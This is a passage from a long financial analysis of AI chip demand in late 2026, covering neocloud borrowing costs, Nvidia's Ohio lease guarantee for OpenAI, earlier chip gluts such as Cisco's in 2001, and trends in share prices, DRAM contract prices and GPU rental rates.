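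In November, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular assets if the borrower fails. CoreWeave is instead arranging a loan tied to customer contracts, which Dina reports may yield 7% to 7.5%, about half as much as its bonds. It also expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months, and has set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. So far, higher borrowing costs have affected CoreWeave's choice of funding more than its spending.

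Nebius, another neocloud, plans to invest about $27 billion this year, according to 박. IREN, which began as a bitcoin miner, is much smaller. Duprey puts its net debt (borrowing minus cash) at $4.43 billion.

### How dearer credit could leave chips unsold

The gap between CoreWeave's two borrowing rates can determine whether a neocloud orders chips. Suppose a neocloud signs a five-year contract with an AI company for $300 million a year. It needs $1 billion of chips and other equipment, which it funds with $150 million of its own money and an $850 million loan repaid in equal yearly installments. Power, rent and staff cost another $60 million a year. Only the interest rates in the table are real.

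| Interest rate | Source of the rate | Loan payment per year | Left for the neocloud per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.25% | Middle of the range for CoreWeave's planned loan | $209 million | $31 million |
| 9.675% | CoreWeave's bonds in June | $222 million | $18 million |
| 15% | The same bonds in mid-October | $254 million | A loss of $14 million |

At 15%, the neocloud loses money even though its customer pays in full and on time, so it has no reason to order the chips. It breaks even at a rate between 12% and 13%. Even at 9.675%, it gets back only about $88 million of its own $150 million over the five years, so the deal makes sense only if the chips are still worth something at the end.

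Late rent can hurt a neocloud as much as a high interest rate. If the neocloud borrows at 7.25% but the data centre opens six months late, it may owe about $104 million before it receives any rent, which is more than three years of its expected surplus. A prepayment would help, and a careful lender might let repayments start later, but the neocloud would probably still postpone its next chip order.

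If the neocloud defaults after one year of payments, it still owes about $703 million. The lenders can take the equipment and will probably look for another operator to serve the same customer. If they find one, the chips stay in use and the default has little effect on the market. If the customer has left too, the lenders have to sell or rent out the equipment at whatever price they can get. A buyer who pays $600 million for it can charge less than a competitor who paid $1 billion for new chips, and the competitor may then order fewer new chips. However, the old chips do less work for the same power, so they compete less well where electricity is scarce.

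This makes loans against chips hard to price. A lender that expects repossessed chips to sell for $600 million will lend much less than one that expects $800 million. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, pays for a growing part of AI infrastructure. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to distressed levels, which raised questions about how lenders were valuing loans against chips.

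If a customer cancels an order, Nvidia can still sell the chips as long as another customer is waiting for them. Kress's August figures implied at least $120 billion of demand next fiscal year that Nvidia could not supply. CoreWeave and Nebius together plan to invest about $65 billion this year, and only part of that goes to Nvidia. Both could stop buying and Nvidia would still sell everything it made, provided that the unmet demand is real. If much of that demand comes from overlapping forecasts, the same cancellations could produce a surplus. The next companies in the queue may also depend on the lenders who have just become nervous.

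### What Nvidia guaranteed in Ohio

Nvidia has reduced the risk for some lenders and landlords by agreeing to cover part of their potential losses. A residual value guarantee is a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum at a later date. For example, if a lender finances chips that cost $100 million, the supplier might guarantee that they will be worth at least $40 million after three years.

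| Value of the chips after three years | Supplier pays | Lender recovers |
|---|---|---|
| $55 million | Nothing | $55 million |
| $40 million | Nothing | $40 million |
| $25 million | $15 million | $40 million |
| $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |

The lender can count on $40 million, so it can lend more or charge less interest. The supplier pays when used chips are cheap, which is probably also when it has trouble selling new ones.

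Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, capped at $105 billion, works differently. It covers land, power and the shell of the buildings, and a fall in their value isn't enough to trigger a payment. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that OpenAI must first default on a lease or become insolvent. SB Energy, the site's SoftBank-owned developer, must then look for another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall.

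If OpenAI defaulted on a lease with a guaranteed value of $100 million and SB Energy recovered $70 million from a new tenant, Nvidia would pay the remaining $30 million. OpenAI would then owe Nvidia that amount, according to Nvidia's filing of 17 August, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). But OpenAI might be unable to repay it so soon after defaulting.

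Dina's distinction between the buildings and OpenAI's rent is less clear in Nvidia's quarterly filing, published nine days later, which limits the guarantees to "defined portions of lease and power payments" (Nvidia, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible if Nvidia and SB Energy calculated the guaranteed value from what OpenAI owes under the lease. In practice, the guarantees protect SB Energy against losing part of OpenAI's rent, but only after SB Energy has tried to replace OpenAI.

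Cheaper chips alone might not cost Nvidia anything under this guarantee. If chips became plentiful while sites with power stayed scarce, another company might pay at least as much as OpenAI for the buildings. Nvidia would lose most if demand for computing fell generally, because it could then have both unsold chips and empty data centres to pay for. Universal Asset Owners, a newsletter for large investors, calls the exposure circular for this reason.

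The cap is much lower than the $250 billion Nvidia was considering in July, mostly because the new guarantee covers only about half of the site. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower than reported* (Hong, 2026) instead treats the final deal as a sign of concern about artificial demand for chips. The July plan was for a 10-gigawatt campus (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Nvidia (2026) says that 10 gigawatts of generation will support 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, so the July figure was about $31 billion per gigawatt of equipment. The final guarantee is about $25 billion per gigawatt for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If Nvidia extended it to the rest of the site at the same rate, the cap would be nearly $200 billion.

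The guarantees cannot cost Nvidia money in 2027. Each generally takes effect when its lease begins, and Nvidia expects to complete the first of nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which starts early in 2028. The guaranteed amount should then fall over each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

OpenAI or its partners still have to pay for the chips. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that Kress gave for Vera Rubin, filling the first 4.25 gigawatts would cost $170 billion. In July, Nvidia was reportedly discussing $350 billion of separate chip financing for the whole campus. Even the financing of the buildings was unsettled in August, when *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI’s Ohio data center* reported that it might include money from SoftBank and a public share sale by SB Energy. A chip supplier that already counts all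 4.25 gigawatts as demand is therefore assuming that someone will finance both the chips and the buildings.

### When a supplier supports its customers

The Ohio guarantee is Nvidia's largest, but the company supports its customers in several other ways. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data centre leases for AI clouds, its term for companies such as neoclouds. It has also promised to rent computing from AI clouds that buy its systems, and has leased data centres that it expects to pass on to others. Those last two commitments total $56 billion in Nvidia's August filing, including $20 billion for the leases.

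A supplier that promises to rent computing from its customers can make demand look firmer than it is. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent up to $60 million of computing from it. If other customers rent all the capacity, the promise costs Nvidia nothing, and Nvidia may receive a share of the neocloud's revenue. If no one else rents any, Nvidia has reported a $100 million sale but must pay its own customer $60 million. Nvidia can use the computing for its research, so the money isn't wasted, but few people would count the sale as $100 million of outside demand.

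Nvidia also spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July, equal to almost a quarter of its revenue. That total doesn't separate investments in customers from those in suppliers and other companies. Nvidia has also announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure, though the parties still had to sign definitive agreements. Those firms' willingness to lend will be better evidence of demand than Nvidia's own support if they bear the losses themselves, but not if Nvidia guarantees their returns.

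Nvidia expects the AI labs it supports to provide a quarter of its business next year. If its revenue reaches $700 billion, that would be about $175 billion of sales. Nvidia isn't providing all of that money, since the labs also have revenue and other investors, but without its help some of them might buy less or buy later.

A company with weak finances normally has to persuade a lender that its customers will pay. When the chip supplier takes on the lender's risk, the lender has less reason to check. The foundry and the memory makers then see a larger order from Nvidia and can't tell how much of it depends on Nvidia's support. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes the arrangement as a very profitable company propping up customers that are losing money. Telecom equipment makers also financed their customers before the crash of 2001.

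In August, Huang denied that the Ohio deal was circular and said Nvidia was using "its scale and long-term visibility" to help. The guarantee does look temporary, since it ends once OpenAI can borrow on its own credit. Many of these deals also have end customers. Intrator said in August that CoreWeave's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", so people were using the chips it had bought. Nvidia can also afford a large mistake. It reported net income of $65.3 billion last quarter, so the whole $105 billion equals less than five months of profit at that rate.

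A guarantee works as a bridge only if the customer's income catches up with its bills. CoreWeave's revenue grew by 168% in a year, but its interest costs grew by 173%, so growth hasn't yet made its debt easier to service. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November. Two months are too few to show that OpenAI will need the guarantee, which doesn't start until 2028, but they weaken the argument that growth will soon make it unnecessary. The argument is more convincing for Anthropic, whose revenue was still growing by 47% a quarter.

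### Are neoclouds only 8% of the market?

Samsung's Kim Yong-kwan told investors that neocloud debt posed little threat to AI and said that neoclouds made up about 8% of the whole market. He didn't define the market in the remarks that 박 reports, and the percentage depends heavily on the definition.

Kim may have meant capital spending. CoreWeave and Nebius plan to invest about $65 billion this year, compared with nearly $800 billion for the five largest hyperscalers. The two neoclouds account for about 7.5% of the total. Including Lambda, Crusoe, IREN and other neoclouds would raise the share above 8%, but including investment by governments and ordinary businesses would lower it. Kim's figure is believable as a share of all spending on AI infrastructure, though perhaps a little low.

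Nvidia reported that its category for AI clouds, industry and enterprise brought in $47.5 billion of its $107.6 billion in data centre revenue last quarter, or 44%. In August, Kress had put this share at about half, as Estrada reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (2026). But the category also includes factories, banks and any other business that buys Nvidia's systems, so the neoclouds' share is at most 44% and probably far lower. Nvidia also recently moved one company from this category to the hyperscalers because the company's business model had changed.

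A rough estimate for Nvidia falls between the two figures. Its data centre revenue should be about $390 billion this fiscal year. If CoreWeave and Nebius spend half of their planned $65 billion on Nvidia's products, they alone will provide about 8% of that revenue. Other neoclouds probably raise the share somewhat. Nvidia is therefore more exposed to neoclouds than Kim's figure suggests, though hyperscalers remain much more important to it.

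Samsung is less directly exposed. Neoclouds get most of their HBM inside the AI chips they buy, and Samsung also sells memory for phones, laptops and other servers. If a neocloud fails, its customers may still need computing and rent it from Microsoft or Oracle, which will need memory too. This supports Kim's view that one company's financial trouble needn't reduce the demand for chips.

The weakness in his argument is that neoclouds share lenders with much larger projects. A fund that loses money on CoreWeave's bonds may ask for higher interest on a data centre for OpenAI or Anthropic, or refuse to lend at all. The neoclouds' share of chip purchases is a poor measure of that risk. In October, as yields on low-rated debt rose, investors were already weighing how much AI companies would need to borrow. Yet a month later CoreWeave was arranging a loan backed by a customer contract at 7% to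 7.5%, so lenders were still willing to finance chips when they trusted the customer.

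## What earlier chip gluts looked like

In 2000 Cisco, the largest maker of the equipment that directs internet traffic, stocked up on scarce parts and lent money to customers. In the spring of 2001 its sales fell by about 30% in a single quarter. Nvidia misjudged demand in 2018 and again in 2022, and memory chip makers had one of their worst slumps in 2022 and 2023. In each case, companies had assumed that orders or purchases made during a boom reflected lasting demand.

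### Cisco, 2000 and 2001

Electronic parts were hard to get in 2000, and buyers exaggerated their needs. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, quoted an analyst who said equipment makers would lie to move up the queue, perhaps asking for 200% more than they expected to use. A consultant added that companies had ordered the same chips from both manufacturers and distributors.

Cisco's own customers may have done the same. In its filing for the quarter to 27 January 2001, Cisco warned that customers facing long waits might "place the same orders" through several of its sales channels, but it didn't say how many had. Plambeck, one of the two researchers who modeled duplicate orders after Cisco's write-off, told MHL News that Intel and other chipmakers ignored bookings data because they couldn't separate duplicates from real demand.

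The January filing contained several warning signs. Sales were up 55% on the year but only 3.5% on the previous quarter. Inventories had more than doubled in six months, and Cisco held about 79 days of stock, up from 47. Customers were taking longer to pay, and more of them wanted loans. Cisco also disclosed that it had more stock than its sales forecasts justified. Yet in February, according to Computerworld's *Cisco misses earnings forecast*, its chief executive, John Chambers, still blamed the quarter partly on a shortage of components, which can happen even when a company has too much other stock.

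On 16 April 2001, Cisco announced 8,500 job cuts and a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory. The final charge was $2.25 billion, a third of Cisco's sales in the January quarter. Sales still rose by 18% over the full financial year, but the company went from a profit of $2.7 billion to a loss of $1 billion. According to its annual report, Cisco also had $1.9 billion of outstanding commitments to lend to customers.

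Orders fell much faster than prices. CFO's figures show that American orders for communications equipment fell 61% in the year to June 2001, while computer prices fell 19% over about the same period. Chip and component factories went from using 97% of their capacity to 66% in three quarters.

Flextronics, which built equipment for Cisco, Lucent, Nortel and Ericsson, could see the combined orders of competing companies, much as TSMC can today. Its inventories grew from $470 million to $1.7 billion during 2000. When CFO magazine asked whether manufacturers like Flextronics could have warned their clients, one of its executives said he didn't think any had. Wei's checks at TSMC could help prevent a repeat.

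Chambers responded to the slump much as Altman now talks about chips. In the April announcement, Cisco kept its long-term forecast of 30% to 50% annual growth for its part of the industry, and Chambers said some periods would fall below that. Confidence in the internet's future was reasonable, but Cisco could not use it to predict when its sales would recover. A year after the announcement, Cisco (2002) reported quarterly sales of $4.8 billion, still 29% below the January 2001 figure.

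### Nvidia's unsold graphics cards

Nvidia misjudged demand in 2018, but duplicate orders played a smaller role. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying graphics cards designed for video games, so sales overstated how many cards gamers wanted. Nvidia also sold through distributors and retailers, so its sales included cards that were still on shop shelves.

The main warning sign, the fall in cryptocurrency prices during 2018, was public. Huang had thought cheaper cards would attract gamers, but he told analysts in November that the "crypto hangover" had lasted longer than he expected (Fortune, 2018). Nvidia's revenue then dropped from $3.18 billion to $2.2 billion in one quarter. *NVIDIA Earnings Report Q4 2019* (Howse, 2019) reported that operating income was 73% lower than a year earlier. In its results, Nvidia (2019) blamed excess stock at its distributors and a weaker market.

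In 2022 demand from miners faded again, and this time Nvidia had also promised to buy parts. Its gaming revenue fell by 44% in one quarter, and its total revenue of $6.7 billion was well short of its $8.1 billion forecast, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022). Nvidia cut prices through its sales partners. Kress, who was already finance chief, attributed the resulting charges to long-term commitments the company had made "during a time of severe component shortages" (Nvidia, 2022).

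GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results* breaks down the $1.22 billion inventory charge. About $570 million was for stock Nvidia already held. The other $650 million, more than half the charge, came from commitments to suppliers. It covered parts Nvidia had agreed to buy but no longer needed, and penalties for cancelling orders or leaving suppliers' capacity idle.

Nvidia could survive a similar mistake today. A charge as large as Cisco's, relative to quarterly sales, would be about $39 billion, or 60% of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit. But that is only a tenth of Nvidia's current supply commitments. If it had to abandon a larger share of them, the loss could be proportionally much worse than Cisco's.

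### The memory slump of 2022 and 2023

Memory makers had the most expensive of these gluts. They had in effect counted the same demand twice, because customers such as computer makers had stockpiled chips in 2021 and needed to buy fewer in 2022.

Prices began to fall in the last quarter of 2021 as demand for some consumer electronics weakened, according to TrendForce research reposted by TechPowerUp. In June 2022, Micron said that PC and phone makers were running down their stocks, and forecast a gross margin of about 42.5% for the next quarter (MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*). Three months later, it announced record annual revenue and, on the same day, plans to halve its spending on chipmaking equipment. Micron called the downturn "unprecedented", according to SiliconANGLE's *Micron to slash spending on new chipmaking gear by 50%* (2022).

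Prices fell most steeply at the end of the year. In one quarter, contract prices for server DRAM dropped by 23% to 28% for the older DDR4 type and by 30% to 35% for the newer DDR5, according to TrendForce figures published by Evertiq. Samsung and SK hynix worsened the slump by shipping more chips as prices fell. Fortune (2023) reported that by January 2023, memory makers held three to four months' supply, more than three times as much as before, and were losing money on every chip.

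Micron's gross margin fell from 47.2% in the quarter ending in March 2022 to 21.9% in the quarter ending in December 2022 and minus 32.7% in the quarter ending in March 2023. Without a $1.43 billion inventory write-down, the last figure would have been about 6%. Micron lost $5.83 billion that financial year, and SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won, or about $6 billion, in 2023 (Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle*).

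The slump probably contributed to the 2026 shortage. In September 2022, SK hynix planned to start building its M15X factory the following month, in time for an upturn it expected in 2025. It was right about the upturn, but construction didn't start until April 2024. Micron broke ground on a factory in Idaho in September 2022 and hoped to produce DRAM there in 2025. It now expects the first wafers in mid-2027.

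### What happened to long-term agreements

Buyers in earlier downturns often got out of their contracts, though usually at a cost. Cisco had set aside $329 million for some of its purchase commitments and settled with suppliers for $200 million, about 61% of what it had expected to pay.

Edaily, a Korean business news service, describes two more cases. In the second half of 2018, memory customers were reducing their stocks and delayed taking chips they had agreed to buy. Memory prices then fell sharply in 2019. In 2012, AMD couldn't use all the wafers it had promised to buy from the foundry GlobalFoundries because PC sales were weak. Its "take-or-pay" contract required it to pay for the wafers whether or not it took them, but GlobalFoundries waived part of the obligation in return for $320 million.

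Long-term agreements gave memory makers little protection in 2022. *Memory makers lock in long-term memory deals as supply crunch drags on* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that DRAM contracts traditionally ran for a quarter or a year. When prices fell, customers could negotiate a lower price at the next renewal without breaking their contracts.

Some suppliers' contracts are tougher today. Fortune (2026) reports that Micron has signed 16 five-year, take-or-pay agreements with binding volumes and strict price terms, and that customers who withdraw don't get their money back. TrendForce's *Memory LTA Outlook* (2026) says memory suppliers are demanding prepayments and minimum prices. Minimum prices would protect suppliers when market prices fall, which fixed volumes alone don't do.

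Industry observers whom Edaily cites still expect customers to renegotiate. AMD's experience suggests that they may succeed, even with take-or-pay terms.

### Jim Handy's forecast

Jim Handy, who runs the chip research firm Objective Analysis, expects the current memory boom to end much like earlier ones. He told The Korea Times that memory makers can produce only as much as they planned for two years ago, when they expected less demand. He considers the resulting high prices temporary and expects them to return eventually to their 2024 level. If the downturn follows the earlier pattern, gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters, according to *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026).

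His account of the shortage fits the factory delays after 2022. The speed he forecasts is harder to support. At a gross margin of 80%, a chip costs a fifth of its price to make, so the price has to fall by 80% before the margin reaches zero. The table assumes that production costs stay the same.

| Price fall each quarter | Gross margin after two quarters | Time until the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
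| 25% | 64% | Between five and six quarters |
| 35% | 53% | Almost four quarters |
| 55% | About 1% | Two quarters |

The worst server DRAM figure for late 2022 is a 35% fall. At that rate, memory makers would still have healthy margins after two quarters. Micron did go from a forecast margin of 42.5% to around zero in two quarters, excluding the write-down, but it started with about half the margin Handy describes.

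Prices could fall faster this time because they have risen so fast. Silicon Almanac cites a TrendForce survey in which contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026. Prices would have to fall by almost 50% to reverse that in one quarter. Idle factories would also raise the cost of each chip. But minimum prices in long-term contracts would slow the decline, so two quarters looks more like a bad case than the most likely one.

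Handy doubts that AI demand is growing fast enough to justify what the largest technology companies spend, which he puts at roughly 40% of their revenue, and expects them to cut back. That would hurt all suppliers. Altman, by contrast, expects demand to keep growing while too many suppliers plan to meet it. OpenAI could then buy everything it planned to, and the losses would fall on the suppliers it doesn't choose. Memory makers would be less affected in this case, unless they have built enough capacity to serve the losing suppliers too.

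Handy gives no date and, in the interview, little evidence that demand for AI is growing too slowly. But a glut doesn't require demand to collapse. Silicon Almanac runs a simple model in which demand grows by 2% a quarter, apart from one small temporary surge, and factories take two years to build. Manufacturers order too much capacity when prices are high, and the price later falls to 56% of production cost. The model shows how Handy's and Altman's concerns could combine, though it isn't a forecast. Factories planned during today's shortage could open just as growth slows.

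### How close the comparison is

Demand for AI chips depends on fewer buyers than demand for graphics cards or PC memory did. The closest parallel is the telecom industry's suppliers. Sales at Altera, a chip designer that relied heavily on makers of communications equipment, fell 25% in one quarter of 2001.

Suppliers are again supporting their customers financially, and on a larger scale. Cisco's $1.9 billion of loan commitments equaled about 9% of its annual sales. Nvidia's promises to customers total roughly $150 billion, more than a third of its expected revenue this fiscal year. The largest is the Ohio guarantee, on which Nvidia may never have to pay anything.

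Most of today's buyers are much stronger financially than the customers who failed in 2001. CFO quotes a consultant who criticised equipment makers for not checking the finances of shaky customers, including dot-com companies. The hyperscalers are among the richest companies in the world, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The neoclouds have heavy debts and look more like the telecom customers.

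AI companies also put most of their chips to work soon after delivery, while much of the excess memory in 2022 sat in warehouses, so hidden stock is less likely to build up. But chips being in use now shows this year's demand, and suppliers must decide how many more to make for 2028. Used equipment can also return to the market, as networking gear did in 2001.

Because all these cases ended badly, they can't show how often a boom leads to a glut. They are better evidence of how quickly a glut develops and how healthy sales can look beforehand. The record for memory chips is fuller. Semiconductor Digest describes 30 years in which the DRAM market alternated between spectacular growth and devastating crashes. Another memory slump is therefore likely at some point, but the record doesn't show when it will come or whether AI chips will follow the same pattern.

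Booms that end without a glut are harder to find, partly because companies then have no glut losses to report. Some companies avoided the 2001 glut. CFO reports that Dell held only a few days of stock because it built computers to order, and that IBM's inventories were at their lowest since 1988. Both still faced the fall in demand, so their experience is evidence that a company can limit its own losses, but it doesn't show that an industry can escape a slump.

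Nvidia's August 2022 inventory charge covered data centre chips as well as gaming chips, which could have looked like the start of a wider glut. But OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and during 2023 Nvidia couldn't make enough data centre chips to meet demand.

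## What share prices, memory prices and rental rates show

By the second half of November 2026, shares in Nvidia, Samsung and SK hynix had fallen by about 30%. Rents for AI chips had also slipped from their highs, but DRAM prices were still rising. A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can fall even while every chip is in use. Memory prices depend on how scarce memory is now. Rents are the most direct sign of whether data centres already have more AI chips than their customers want.

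### Shares and the timing of Altman's remarks

Nvidia's shares had fallen 28.88% in a month by around midday on 17 November, when Duprey wrote about the Semafor interview. Samsung's shares fell about 33% and SK hynix's about 34% over the three months to 20 November, according to Lee. Both had soared until June. They fell even though Samsung had just made the largest quarterly operating profit of any company in the world.

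| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-October | Investors worry about data centres and neocloud debt |
| 11 November | Financial News publishes Altman's remarks to Samsung; Nvidia falls about 8% in after-hours trading on reports about Huang |
| 12 November | Huang resigns; Nvidia falls more than 13% at the open, then recovers much of the loss |
| 16 November | Altman speaks at Semafor's event |
| 17 November | Nvidia reports its results |
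| 25 November | TrendForce lowers its memory forecast; news spreads of cuts in chip rents |

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO, according to ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026) reported that he also left the board and that the research firm Bernstein halved its target for Nvidia's share price. The shares closed at $166.19, down 4.34% on the day, according to AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Without that day's drop, Nvidia would still have lost about 26% over the month, so the resignation accounts for only a small part of the fall.

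The timing also suggests that Altman's warning had little effect on Duprey's figure. Semafor's account of the interview appeared on the evening of 16 November, so the figure includes at most a few hours of trading after it. The Samsung remarks had been public for less than a week. Investors had begun to worry about the data centre build-out well before Altman went to Yongin, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*.

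Attributing any of the fall to Altman would require comparing share prices in the hours after each publication with those of companies that have no stake in AI chips. Samsung's shares would be a better test than Nvidia's, because investors in Seoul may have had time to react to the Yongin remarks before the reports about Huang. The effect of the Semafor interview would be harder to test because Nvidia published its results a day later.

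Nvidia's share price suggests that investors doubted its growth would last. The company earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter, or $10.80 a year at that rate, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The closing price on 12 November was about 15 times that annual figure. If earnings grew by 75%, in line with Nvidia's revenue forecast, the same price would be less than 9 times earnings. Investors who trusted the forecast and expected earnings to hold up afterwards would normally pay more. Part of the discount may reflect the turmoil in Nvidia's leadership, which continued when Huang offered to return and the board refused.

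Falling share prices can also reduce chip purchases. At lower prices, CoreWeave's plan to sell up to 35 million new shares raises less money, and the AMD shares that OpenAI can earn are worth less. Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies on 25 October, including $44.2 billion in listed shares, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* (2026). A long slump in share prices would leave Nvidia with less money to support customers.

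### Memory is still scarce

Memory makers sell most of their output at contract prices, which they typically renegotiate every quarter. The rest trades on the spot market, for immediate delivery. Suppose a customer has a contract at $10 a chip and the spot price drops to $8. The customer can buy any extra chips at $8, and will ask for a price close to that at the next negotiation. Spot prices therefore tend to change direction before contract prices do. They can also mislead, because the spot market is small enough for a few traders clearing their stock to move prices.

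Long-term agreements further slow changes in contract prices. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that prices for some server DRAM rose more slowly than the market in the fourth quarter because agreements kept them within a set band.

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and have risen more slowly each quarter since. The figures for the second and third quarters come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). TrendForce's forecasts for the fourth quarter and for 2027 come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

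| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract price | Price level, end of 2025 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 93% to 98% | 196 |
| Q2 2026 | About 80% | 352 |
| Q3 2026 | About 40% | 493 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 10% to 15% | 554 |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | 5% to 10% | 596 |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | 3% to 8% | 629 |
| Q3 2027 (forecast) | 0% to 5% | 644 |
| Q4 2027 (forecast) | 0% to 5% | 660 |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies the midpoints together. It shows why slower price increases don't amount to a surplus, since memory makers still earn very high profits if the price levels off at more than six times its starting point.

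The same arithmetic makes TrendForce's revenue forecast less impressive. On 25 November, TrendForce predicted DRAM sales of $1.153 trillion in 2027, up 69%, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). If contract prices stayed at their level in the last quarter of 2026, the average price in 2027 would be about 39% higher than in 2026, so more than half of the predicted growth would come from price rises that have already happened.

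Shop prices change faster than contract prices but lag spot prices because retailers sell their existing stock first. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that an American buyer paid about $675 for 32 gigabytes of DDR5 at the end of November, or about $2.64 per gigabit, and that the price was still rising. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. HBM is much harder to make than DDR5, so the small gap between the DDR5 price and the low end of that range is another sign of how scarce ordinary DRAM has become.

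Some of the scarcity may come from precautionary buying. 蘇 reports that PC makers kept buying DRAM in the fourth quarter because they expected supply to be tight in 2027, even though expensive memory was hurting laptop sales. Memory makers are also holding back shipments. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) quotes industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total DRAM supply to grow in 2027, so these sources probably mean the supply left for buyers outside the data centre business.

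According to TrendForce's November forecast, some cloud companies began to cut their orders for server memory and storage in the fourth quarter. Other cloud companies quickly took up the DRAM, which suggests that the buyers waiting for it actually needed it.

NAND flash, the memory used for storage, did much worse. In early October, TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to rise by 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter. By 25 November, it expected them to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling from the second quarter on, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). A memory market can evidently go from shortage to oversupply within about two quarters.

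High memory prices don't guarantee that AI chips will sell, because both come out of the same budgets. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicted that the large cloud companies' capital spending would grow by 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 the companies spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48. TrendForce has since lowered its memory forecast, and part of what Nvidia charges pays for the memory in its systems. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth.

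### Rents for installed chips

Chip rents fell during 2025, mainly because smaller providers were cutting their prices, as TrendForce noted at the time. By early 2026, rents were rising. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI companies find chips to rent, compared the search to booking seats "on the last flight out".

Rents were still high when Nvidia reported its results. Customers were renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, at twice the original price, and the B300, a later Blackwell chip, rented for over 60% more than at its launch. Both figures come from DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a short summary of Nvidia's call. But the renewal figure compares the new price with one agreed perhaps two or three years earlier, so it can't show how rents changed in the past month.

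More recent figures from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rental deals, appear in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Chinese financial news report. The highs in the table are calculated from the reported falls.

| Chip | Generation | Recent high, per hour | Around 23 November, per hour | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Hopper | About $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
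| B200 | Blackwell | About $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | Later Blackwell | About $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

After these falls, rental prices moved in different directions. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the H200 and the older H100 also rose.

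Newer chips usually push down the rent of older ones because they do more work for the same power. In the autumn of 2026, though, rent fell the most for the B300, the newest chip in the table. At their highs, the B300 cost about 44% more to rent than the B200, but by 28 November it cost only 14% more. Vera Rubin may be part of the reason, since customers willing to pay extra for the fastest chips can now wait for something better.

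The most discussed cuts came from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI chips on a large scale. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis told clients SpaceX had cut its rent for small groups of Blackwell chips by up to 35%. The rent fell from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for far more chips. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were scarce, and that premium has largely gone.

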